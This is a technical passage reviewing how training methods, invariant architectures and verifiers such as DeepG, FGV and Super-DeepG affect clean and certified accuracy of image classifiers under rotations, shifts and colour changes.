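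Sehwag and colleagues also compared random with worst-of-ten training on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, using an 18-layer network. The two methods gave similar accuracy, both clean and under attack, but random training took about a sixth of the computation. This disagrees with the ImageNet results of Engstrom and colleagues, where worst-case training was 20 points more accurate under attack. The smaller number of classes may explain the difference. The difference would also fit the suspicion that something went wrong in Engstrom and colleagues' random-transformation runs.

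### Why the datasets differ

Training on transformed images raised clean accuracy slightly on MNIST, and raised it on SVHN when the method was good enough. It lowered accuracy by a point or two on CIFAR-10 and by zero to ten points on ImageNet. These differences are partly due to the baselines. Standard training on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet already shifts images by cropping them, so further shifts help less. Without crops in the CIFAR-10 baseline, the loss from random transformations nearly disappears.

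Whether rotated images occur in the test set also matters. House numbers in SVHN appear at many angles, so a network that has learned to read tilted digits can use that skill on the unaltered images. Most objects in CIFAR-10 photographs are upright, so learning to recognize rotated ones does not help there. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this: if a label is equally probable for all transformed versions of an image, and all those versions occur in the data, then the most accurate predictor must treat them alike. The gains on SVHN fit the theorem, but plain random transformations lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, which shows that natural variation in the data is not enough by itself to produce a gain.

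A transformation can also remove evidence about the label. Tilting a photograph by up to 30 degrees probably removes little, because a picture's tilt is almost no help in telling a cat from a truck. Colour is more informative, since a blue background makes a ship or an aeroplane more likely. None of the rotation experiments measured how much a network relies on orientation. Comparing accuracy on classes that always appear upright with accuracy on classes that don't would be one way to measure this.

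If rotated copies do harm because data are scarce, as in the regression example of Raghunathan and colleagues, the predicted loss on ImageNet depends on how training-set size is measured. ImageNet should suffer least if the total matters, since it has 1.2 million images, but most if the number per class matters, since it has only about 1,200 per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10 and about 6,000 for MNIST. Losses from random transformations are larger on datasets with fewer images per class, but losses from worst-case training don't follow that order. Engstrom and colleagues used a different architecture for each dataset, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size, which would require testing one dataset cut to several sizes.

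The evidence on capacity is better. A ResNet-50 kept its full clean accuracy on ImageNet after worst-case training, so it had enough capacity to handle both upright and rotated photographs. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks*, searched for the most harmful combination of geometric transformations for 18 ImageNet classifiers, including residual networks and the newer vision transformers. Networks with more parameters tended to be more robust, and extra depth helped more than extra width. This correlation between size and robustness comes from networks with different designs, so it can't show whether larger networks lose less clean accuracy when they train on transformed images.

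None of these experiments varied the length of training while holding the transformations fixed. Yang and colleagues trained every method for 80,000 steps on CIFAR-10, about 100 passes through the training images, and Engstrom and colleagues used the standard schedules. Both are far longer than the two passes for which Li and colleagues fine-tuned their certified ImageNet classifiers. The worst-case ImageNet network had a full schedule and lost no clean accuracy, so short fine-tuning is a plausible cause of some of the certified classifiers' loss, but the networks also differ in pixel noise and the choice of rotations.

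### Training for votes that carry a guarantee

Experiments with guarantees are rarer. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, trained 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 with different amounts of random colour change. Their classifier makes one randomly altered copy of each image and classifies that copy, without a vote. The guarantee concerns accuracy over the whole distribution of images. If an attacker changes the images by ε on average, in the units of the transformation, and the random change is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, accuracy falls by at most

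erf(ε / (2√2·σ)),

where erf is the error function, a standard function that rises from 0 to 1. With σ = 10 and ε = 1, the fall is at most 4 percentage points. The attacker may change some images greatly and leave others alone, and no single image has a certificate of its own.

The result is clearest for hue, because hues form a circle. Random changes spread evenly over all hues cancel out any hue shift an attacker makes, as random rotations over the full circle cancel out a rotation. The attack therefore can't lower accuracy, and certified accuracy is also a lower bound on clean accuracy. Certified accuracy was 87.9% for the network trained on the full range of hues and generally lower for networks trained on narrower ranges, so the training had to match the random change that the guarantee uses.

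Kumar and colleagues built another classifier whose accuracy can't fall when the balance of red, green and blue changes. It keeps one colour channel at random, brightens it to full range and blackens the other two. Its certified accuracy was 87.1%. Since this architecture usually reaches about 94%, the losses are around 6 points for hue and 7 for colour balance. Both transformations are exact and need no pixel noise, so these losses have other causes. Discarding colour removes evidence about the class, and relying on a single copy probably lowers accuracy too, because a vote would correct some of the errors.

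Kumar and colleagues also compared the certified accuracy with the accuracy of the two base networks, one trained with colour changes and one without, under random colour shifts. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was close to the accuracy of the network trained with colour changes, and almost equal to it for hue. It was often higher than the accuracy of the network trained without them. The attack on the base networks was mild because it used random shifts instead of searching for harmful ones.

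In *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues added various augmentations to training with pixel noise and certified the networks against l2 perturbations. One augmentation, FourierMix, combines random rotations, shifts and similar changes with alterations to an image's coarse and fine patterns. They report the average certified radius, which counts a misclassified image as zero.

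| Training | CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | ImageNet, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.461 | 0.600 |
| Noise and FourierMix | 0.455 | – |
| Noise and consistency penalty | 0.535 | 0.736 |
| Noise, FourierMix and the same type of penalty | 0.522 | 0.751 |

Adding transformations made little difference to the radius, while the penalty raised it considerably. A network that has to withstand noise can therefore also learn from transformed images without losing much certified robustness to pixel changes. The effect on clean accuracy is unclear from the average radius, because a network that classifies every image correctly with a radius of 0.5 has the same average as one that classifies half of them correctly with a radius of 1. The augmented networks also received noise on only half of their training images, so augmentation was not the only difference.

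Sun and colleagues found another reason to combine the two. Networks trained on pixel noise alone lost up to 54% of their average certified radius on images with fog, frost, snow, or altered brightness or contrast. These changes vary slowly across a picture, whereas independent pixel noise is mostly fine-grained. On a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, FourierMix with a two-level penalty raised the average certified radius from 0.363 to 0.460.

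### Losses confined to a few classes

Average clean accuracy can hide large losses in particular classes. Engstrom and colleagues' worst-case network scored 0.2 points higher than the undefended one on ImageNet, but the average would be the same if 100 of the thousand classes had each lost 10 points and the other 900 had each gained 1.3. *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) and *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) reported that augmentation lowered accuracy on some classes even though the average was good.

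Certification can't recover such a loss, because a class's certified accuracy is never higher than its clean accuracy. Mohapatra and colleagues showed that smoothing with pixel noise can also shrink the region of inputs assigned to some classes, and a class affected by both problems would lose more accuracy than the average loss across classes. The certified results for rotation and scaling on ImageNet come from 500 test images, or one for every two classes, which is far too few to detect losses in individual classes.

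### Invariance built into the network

Researchers can design a network to be invariant to transformations instead of training it on transformed images. If its output is exactly the same for every allowed transformation of an image, its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy and no further check is necessary. It is difficult to build a network that is exactly invariant and still accurate.

Yang and colleagues tested three such designs. G-ResNet44 applies each of its filters in mirror image and in four orientations a quarter turn apart, which gives no protection against, for instance, a 20-degree turn. Spatial transformer networks and equivariant transformer networks contain a module that estimates how an image is transformed and compensates for it. With ordinary training, the three designs were only 13% to 37% accurate on SVHN under the attack with rotations and shifts, and G-ResNet44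 was 17% accurate on CIFAR-10.

When trained on random rotations, the special designs lost less clean accuracy than the plain network. On CIFAR-10, G-ResNet44 lost 0.3 points (from 93.4% to 93.1%), compared with 2.2 for the plain network, though this advantage may come partly from size, since G-ResNet44 is deeper than the 32-layer network. On SVHN, the two designs with a compensating module lost less than 0.1 points, while G-ResNet44 lost 1.0 and the plain network 1.5. With a consistency penalty, the plain network matched or beat the special designs under attack, and on SVHN it also had higher clean accuracy.

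Translation should be easier because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) modified VGG-16, an older network whose final layers depend on where each pattern appears in the image. They used global average pooling, which reduces each map of a pattern's locations to a single average, and tested the networks on 160 ImageNet classes with shifts of up to 50 pixels in each direction.

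| Network | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean loss compared with unshifted images | Implied clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 64% | 9 points | 73% |
| Pooling in place of the dense final layers | 66.4% | 6 points | 72% |
| Pooling at several depths | 63.6% | 5 points | 69% |

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues define the loss as accuracy on unshifted images minus accuracy on shifted ones, so the last column adds the first two to give clean accuracy. Clean accuracy was about 4 points lower for the most stable version than for the unmodified network, and about one point lower for the simpler version, which is within rounding error. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues argue that building in invariance is more efficient than augmentation, but they compared the new networks only with the unmodified one, not with a network trained on shifted images.

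Pooling didn't make the networks fully invariant either. Earlier layers divide the image into small windows and keep only the largest value in each, and a shift changes which values share a window. For example, if the row 0, 5, 3, 0, 0, 0 is divided into windows of two, the largest values are 5, 3 and 0, with an average of 2.7. Shifting the row one place to the right gives 0, 0, 5, 3, 0, 0, so the largest values are 0, 5 and 0, with an average of 1.7. After a shift of two places, the average is 2.7 again. Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on MNIST, where accuracy recovered whenever the shift was a multiple of the window size.

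Because the modified networks remain sensitive to translation, they would still need a certificate for it, and their averages over many shifts don't measure performance under the worst shift. The change of architecture didn't protect against rotation, as the accuracy of all versions fell steadily when the angle grew from 0 to 20 degrees.

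## Deterministic certificates and certified training

Deterministic certification uses neither noise nor voting, so any loss of clean accuracy must come from training or the choice of architecture. Both depend on the verifier, because its bounds include images that the transformations can't produce, and the network must provably classify those correctly too.

### Interval bounds on one rotated pixel

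The simplest verifiers compute a lowest and a highest possible brightness for each pixel. For example, suppose an image is rotated by an angle θ between 0 and 3 degrees, and a pixel ten pixels to the right of the centre lies in a uniform grey area with brightness 0.5. Its source point is (10 cos θ, −10 sin θ), so the horizontal position lies between 9.986 and 10 and the vertical position between −0.523 and 0. Bilinear interpolation therefore gives the original pixel a weight between 0.47 and 1, the pixel below it a weight between 0 and 0.52, and two other pixels weights close to zero. Multiplying every weight by 0.5 and adding the lowest and highest values separately gives an interval from 0.24 to 0.77.

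The real brightness is 0.5 at every angle, because the four weights always sum to 1. The interval calculation doesn't account for this, so its bounds include cases where all the weights take their highest values together. The error shrinks as the range of angles narrows, and for a range of 0.03 degrees the interval is only 0.497 to 0.503. Verifiers therefore split a wide range into small pieces and check each one.

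Intervals also don't capture how pixels change together. Suppose one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 as the image turns, while its neighbour darkens from 1 to 0 at the same rate. A neuron that adds the two always gets a sum of 1, but the intervals allow any sum from 0 to 2. The same happens in every later layer, so the bounds get looser as the network gets deeper.

### Linear bounds

DeepG, a 2019 verifier by Balunovic and colleagues, bounds each pixel's value with linear functions of the rotation angle, which preserves information about how pixels vary together as the angle changes. They demonstrate the bounds on one pixel of an MNIST digit, for rotations from 0 to 45 degrees.

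The method computes the pixel's brightness at five angles, from 0.98 at 0.1 radians (6 degrees) to 0.44 at 0.7 radians (40 degrees), and finds the best line that stays at or below all five points, which is 1.07 − 0.90θ, with θ in radians. This line may still rise above the true curve between the sampled angles. The curve's slope has a known limit, so checking enough angles shows that the line exceeds the curve by at most 0.08, plus a tolerance of 0.02. Lowering the line by 0.10 gives 0.97 − 0.90θ, which is a valid lower bound at every angle in the range. The same procedure gives a line above the curve. At 6 degrees the lower line is at 0.88, whereas a single interval covering the whole range could have a lower bound no higher than 0.44.

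DeepG fits linear bounds to the whole transformation, including the interpolation. Balunovic and colleagues also tried linear bounds for each arithmetic step in turn, but the looseness accumulated from step to step. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, interval bounds certified no images, the step-by-step linear bounds certified 14%, and DeepG certified 90%.

For rotations of up to 10 degrees on CIFAR-10, interval bounds certified 28.4% of the correctly classified images and DeepG certified 87.8%. DeepG's tighter bounds roughly tripled the number of certified images, and clean accuracy did not change because both methods were applied to the same network.

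Cutting the range into smaller pieces can have a similar effect. In 2026, Cohen and colleagues tested DeepG on an MNIST network with rotations of up to 30 degrees. It certified 86 of 100 images with 6-degree pieces and 98 with 1-degree pieces. The network classified 98 of the unaltered images correctly, so with 1-degree pieces DeepG certified every correctly classified image. The 12 images it missed with 6-degree pieces were therefore missed only because the bounds were loose.

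More elaborate bounds bring smaller gains. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* replaces each linear bound with two joined segments and uses a more exact method to carry the bounds through the network. With ten pieces, the two changes together raised the certified share of correctly classified MNIST images from 87.8% to 92.9%. The more exact method with ordinary linear bounds reached 90.8%.

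### Training a network for its verifier

DeepG needed 78 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image, which is far too slow for use at every training step. In 2022, Yang and colleagues published the Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV), which returns to using intervals and computes them for many images and pieces at once on a graphics processor. It splits rotations of up to 10 degrees into 100,000 pieces of 0.0002 degrees each and takes about half a second to check a CIFAR-10 image.

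This is fast enough for Certified Geometric Training (CGT), which includes the verifier's bounds in the training loss. At each step, CGT draws a random parameter α, such as an angle, from the whole range to be certified. It then minimizes

κ · ℓ(f(φ(x, α)), y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(f̂(φ(x, [α − ν, α + ν])), y).

Here f gives the network's score for each class, y is the true label and ℓ is the ordinary training loss. The worst-case scores f̂ combine the lower bound on the true class's score with the upper bounds on the other classes' scores, over a small interval of width 2ν around α.

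Suppose that, of two classes, the right one scores 3 at the drawn angle and the other scores 2. The network is correct, and its ordinary loss is 0.31. If the bounds are 2 to 4 for the right class and 1 to 3 for the other, the worst case is a score of 2 for the right class and 3 for the other. The verifier can't prove the answer, and the worst-case loss is 1.31. With κ = 0.5, the total loss is 0.81. Training has to separate the class scores further or narrow the bounds to reduce this total.

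Training starts with the ordinary loss alone. Then κ falls gradually from 1 to 0.5, while ν grows from zero to its final value. The ordinary loss also uses the transformed image, so CGT includes training on randomly transformed images.

Training a network to have narrow bounds restricts what it can compute. If each input to a neuron is uncertain by ±r, the calculated uncertainty in their weighted sum is ±r times the sum of the absolute weights. For example, a neuron that detects an edge by subtracting one pixel from the next has weights of 1 and −1. If each pixel is uncertain by ±0.02, the calculated uncertainty in their difference is ±0.04, even if both pixels always brighten by the same amount and their difference never changes. CGT therefore discourages large weights that cancel each other out, although they may help tell classes apart. This effect is stronger when the training intervals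 are wider.

### What "state-of-the-art" clean accuracy means

Yang and colleagues report that CGT networks consistently achieve state-of-the-art clean accuracy and certified robustness. They compare these with the networks of Balunovic and colleagues, which were certified with DeepG. Those networks have the same small architectures but were trained by combining randomly transformed images with adversarial training against l∞ perturbations, using projected gradient descent (PGD), a step-by-step search for the most harmful pixel changes.

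| Guarantee | PGD training, clean | DeepG, certified (100 images) | CGT, clean | FGV, certified (10,000 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 99.1% | 86% | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | 99.1% | 77% | 99.2% | 89.8% |
| MNIST, scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast and brightness | 99.3% | 34% | 99.1% | 92.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 71.2% | 65% | 80.5% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 68.5% | 39% | 70.1% | 51.0% |
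| CIFAR-10, scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast and brightness | 73.2% | 43% | 71.3% | 42.3% |

"Consistently" is too strong, since CGT had lower clean accuracy in the last row. Comparing CGT with PGD training also can't measure how much CGT lowers clean accuracy, because adversarial training lowers it too.

Yang and colleagues report a better baseline in an appendix. They trained networks of the same size in four ways and certified them all with FGV.

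| Training | MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels: clean / certified | CIFAR-10, rotation 10°: clean / certified |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed images only | 99.4% / 0% | 83.7% / 0.04% |
| Transformed images and PGD | 99.4% / 0% | 76.7% / 38.8% |
| Transformed images and norm-ball intervals | 98.5% / 82.6% | 62.2% / 46.4% |
| CGT | 99.2% / 89.8% | 80.5% / 63.2% |

CGT lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points on MNIST and 3.2 points on CIFAR-10 compared with training on transformed images alone. The CIFAR-10 difference is too large to be sampling error on 10,000 test images, although each figure seems to come from a single training run. The loss relative to an undefended model may be nearer 6 points than 3 on CIFAR-10, because the baseline also learned from rotated images, and Engstrom and colleagues found that training with random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy there by 2.6 points in a larger network.

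With the same architecture and range of angles, PGD training reached 76.7% in the CGT paper and 71.2% in the networks of Balunovic and colleagues. CGT's nine-point lead on CIFAR-10 rotation therefore shrinks by more than half when CGT is compared with a PGD network from the same laboratory.

CGT improved ordinary performance in one experiment, where Yang and colleagues trained a network to predict steering angles from road photographs. Its mean error fell from 6.07 to 5.36 degrees, which they attribute to less overfitting. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off random neurons during training, reduced the error further, to 4.85 degrees. But without CGT, the certified bounds for rotations of up to 2 degrees allowed almost any steering angle.

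### Wider intervals cost more accuracy

CGT's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was ten points higher for rotations of up to 10 degrees than for rotations of up to 2 degrees with 2% shearing, although the range of angles was five times as wide. The width of the pixel intervals used in training may explain this. The table gives the width of each image's widest pixel interval, in grey levels, averaged over images.

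| CIFAR-10 guarantee | Widest pixel interval in training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation 10° | 0.2 grey levels | 80.5% |
| Scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast and brightness | 3.2 grey levels | 71.3% |
| Rotation 2° and shearing 2% | 7.2 grey levels | 70.1% |

When the angle is the only parameter, the verifier can divide its range into 100,000 small pieces. With two parameters, the numbers of pieces multiply, so each piece has to be larger and the network must be trained to withstand looser bounds. The low clean accuracy in the last two rows is probably due more to the size of the pieces than to any difficulty in recognising an image rotated by 1 or 2 degrees.

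A controlled experiment by Yang and colleagues supports this. For rotation with shearing, they varied only the width of the training intervals and certified every network using the same pieces of the parameter range. As the intervals grew from the size of those pieces to about three times that size, clean accuracy fell from 73.5% to 66.6%, while certified accuracy rose from 45.6% to a peak of 51.7% and then slipped to 50.8%. For scaling on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, training with wider intervals lowered clean accuracy from 28.5% to 25.2% and raised certified accuracy from 9.4% to 16.5%.

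The norm-ball network in the earlier table fits the same pattern. Its training allowed every pixel to vary by 2 grey levels either way, an interval nearly 20 times as wide as the widest in CGT's rotation training. Its clean accuracy was only 62.2%. On MNIST, CGT's intervals were often at least 60 grey levels wide, but hardly any clean accuracy was lost, probably because white digits on black remain readable under changes of that size.

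### Tight bounds at higher speed

In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues published Super-DeepG, which computes DeepG's linear bounds on a graphics processor. DeepG calls an optimization program to find the best line for each pixel. The best line must touch at least one of the sampled points, so Super-DeepG tries each point, uses a short formula to find the best slope there, and keeps the best result. It also replaces DeepG's step-by-step search for the line's largest error with a single check on an even grid of angles. For the MNIST rotations, Super-DeepG reduced the time per image from 211 seconds to 0.4.

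Cohen and colleagues tested the verifiers on the PGD-trained networks of Balunovic and colleagues, using the first 100 test images.

| Guarantee | Clean accuracy | FGV, best certified accuracy | Super-DeepG, certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation 30° | 98% | 70% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation 10° | 74% | 23% | 65% |
| CIFAR-10, scaling 1% | 79% | 24% | 75% |
| CIFAR-10, shearing 2% | 72% | 23% | 69% |

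On CIFAR-10, Super-DeepG's certified accuracy is only 3 to 9 points below clean accuracy. The original DeepG also certified 65% for rotation, but took 40 minutes per image, while Super-DeepG takes a few seconds.

When Cohen and colleagues say these networks had no geometric training, they mean only that the networks had no CGT. Balunovic and colleagues had trained them both on transformed images and against norm-bounded attacks. The norm-based training matters because a network that tolerates small pixel changes also tolerates slack in the bounds. Pixel noise plays a similar role in smoothing certificates for rotation, which also require less robustness to pixel changes when the bound is tighter.

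FGV's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rotation rose from 19% with pieces of 0.0002 degrees to 23% with pieces a tenth as wide, and stayed at 23% when the pieces shrank tenfold again. In exact arithmetic, the intervals close in on the network's real scores as the pieces shrink, so FGV should eventually certify every image that DeepG can. Rounding error or another implementation detail may explain why it stopped improving. The gap between 23% and 65% shows that linear bounds have a large practical advantage, but it doesn't prove that intervals can't work on these networks.

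### Part of the cost belongs to the verifier

For any number of pieces that is practical to compute, a looser verifier needs a network that can be certified even with looser bounds, and training for this can lower clean accuracy. Balunovic and colleagues give an example with two larger CIFAR-10 networks and rotations of up to 2 degrees. One network was trained with PGD and the other with DiffAI, which, like CGT, includes a verifier's bounds in the loss, but for norm-bounded changes.

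| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified by intervals (share of correct answers) | Certified by DeepG (share of correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny, PGD | 83.8% | 1.3% | 91.1% |
| ResNet-18, DiffAI | 40.2% | 77.8% | 82.2% |

With interval bounds, only the DiffAI network had a useful certified share, and it misclassified most unaltered images. With linear bounds, the PGD network, which was far more accurate on unaltered images, also had the higher certified share. The networks differ in architecture, so training alone doesn't explain the 44-point difference in clean accuracy, but the two columns for each network differ only in the bounds.

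Tight bounds can also reduce the need for norm-based training, at least on MNIST. Balunovic and colleagues compared training methods for shifts of up to 2 pixels. When a network was trained only on shifted images, DeepG certified 46.5% of its correct answers, while intervals certified none. Adding PGD training raised DeepG's share to 77%.

On CIFAR-10 rotations, the CGT network, designed for loose intervals, had 80.5% clean accuracy, compared with 71.2% for the PGD network, which needs linear bounds. A tighter verifier therefore doesn't always allow higher clean accuracy. CGT could use very narrow intervals here, while PGD training defended against pixel changes, which the certificate didn't require. Cohen and colleagues also ran Super-DeepG on the CGT network and certified 63.1% of images, almost the same as FGV's 63.2%. They had chosen the piece size to match FGV's result, so the similar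 figures don't show that linear bounds add nothing on such networks.

### Tiny ImageNet

The difference in clean accuracy is largest on Tiny ImageNet. Yang and colleagues used CGT to train a seven-layer network and a larger Wide ResNet. Cohen and colleagues tested an existing network on the first 100 test images. That network came from a 2024 verification competition and had not been trained for geometric robustness. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

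| Guarantee | CGT, seven layers, FGV | CGT, Wide ResNet, FGV | No geometric training, FGV | No geometric training, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 5° | 26.0% / 13.1% | 32.2% / 17.4% | 59% / 10% | 59% / 18% |
| Scaling 2% | 26.1% / 15.2% | 33.1% / 21.3% | 59% / 35% | 59% / 36% |
| Shearing 2% | 27.3% / 18.7% | 35.5% / 25.7% | 59% / 47% | 59% / 48% |

A clean accuracy of 59% measured on 100 images has a standard error of about 5 points, so the lead of more than 20 points over the CGT networks is far larger than the sampling error. The competition network also had clearly higher certified accuracy for scaling and shearing, but its 18% for rotation is about the same as the Wide ResNet's 17.4%.

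Linear bounds account for little of this lead in scaling and shearing, where FGV came within a point of Super-DeepG. FGV made up for its looser bounds, without CGT, by using much finer pieces than Yang and colleagues had used, about 29 times finer for scaling. This took 13 seconds per image instead of a fraction of a second. For rotation, FGV ran out of memory before it could go beyond 10%.

These comparisons don't isolate CGT's effect on clean accuracy, because the competition network may differ from the other two in architecture and in the rest of its training. Yang and colleagues report no results for an undefended network of the same size on Tiny ImageNet. For context, they cite networks of the same two designs that Xu and colleagues trained for certificates against l∞ changes of one grey level. Those networks had clean accuracies of 21.6% and 27.8%, about 4 to 8 points below the CGT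 networks.

### Small networks

Much of the accuracy gap between certified networks and the best image classifiers exists even without certified training. The CIFAR-10 network in the CGT experiments has three convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. Trained on rotated images but without CGT, it reached 83.7%, about 10 points below the 94% that a 110-layer residual network normally achieves. CGT lowered accuracy by another 3.2 points. The rotated training images may account for some of the 10-point gap, but most of it is probably due to the network's small size.

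Verifiers work better on small networks because in larger ones the bounds loosen with each layer and the computation takes longer. In 2019, propagating DeepG's bounds through ResNet-18 took 1,652 seconds per image, even for rotations of 2 degrees. Results from CGT, which can handle larger networks, give some idea of how much accuracy is lost by using a small one. On Tiny ImageNet, its clean accuracy was 6 to 8 points higher with the Wide ResNet than with the seven-layer network, and its certified accuracy was 4 to 7 points higher.
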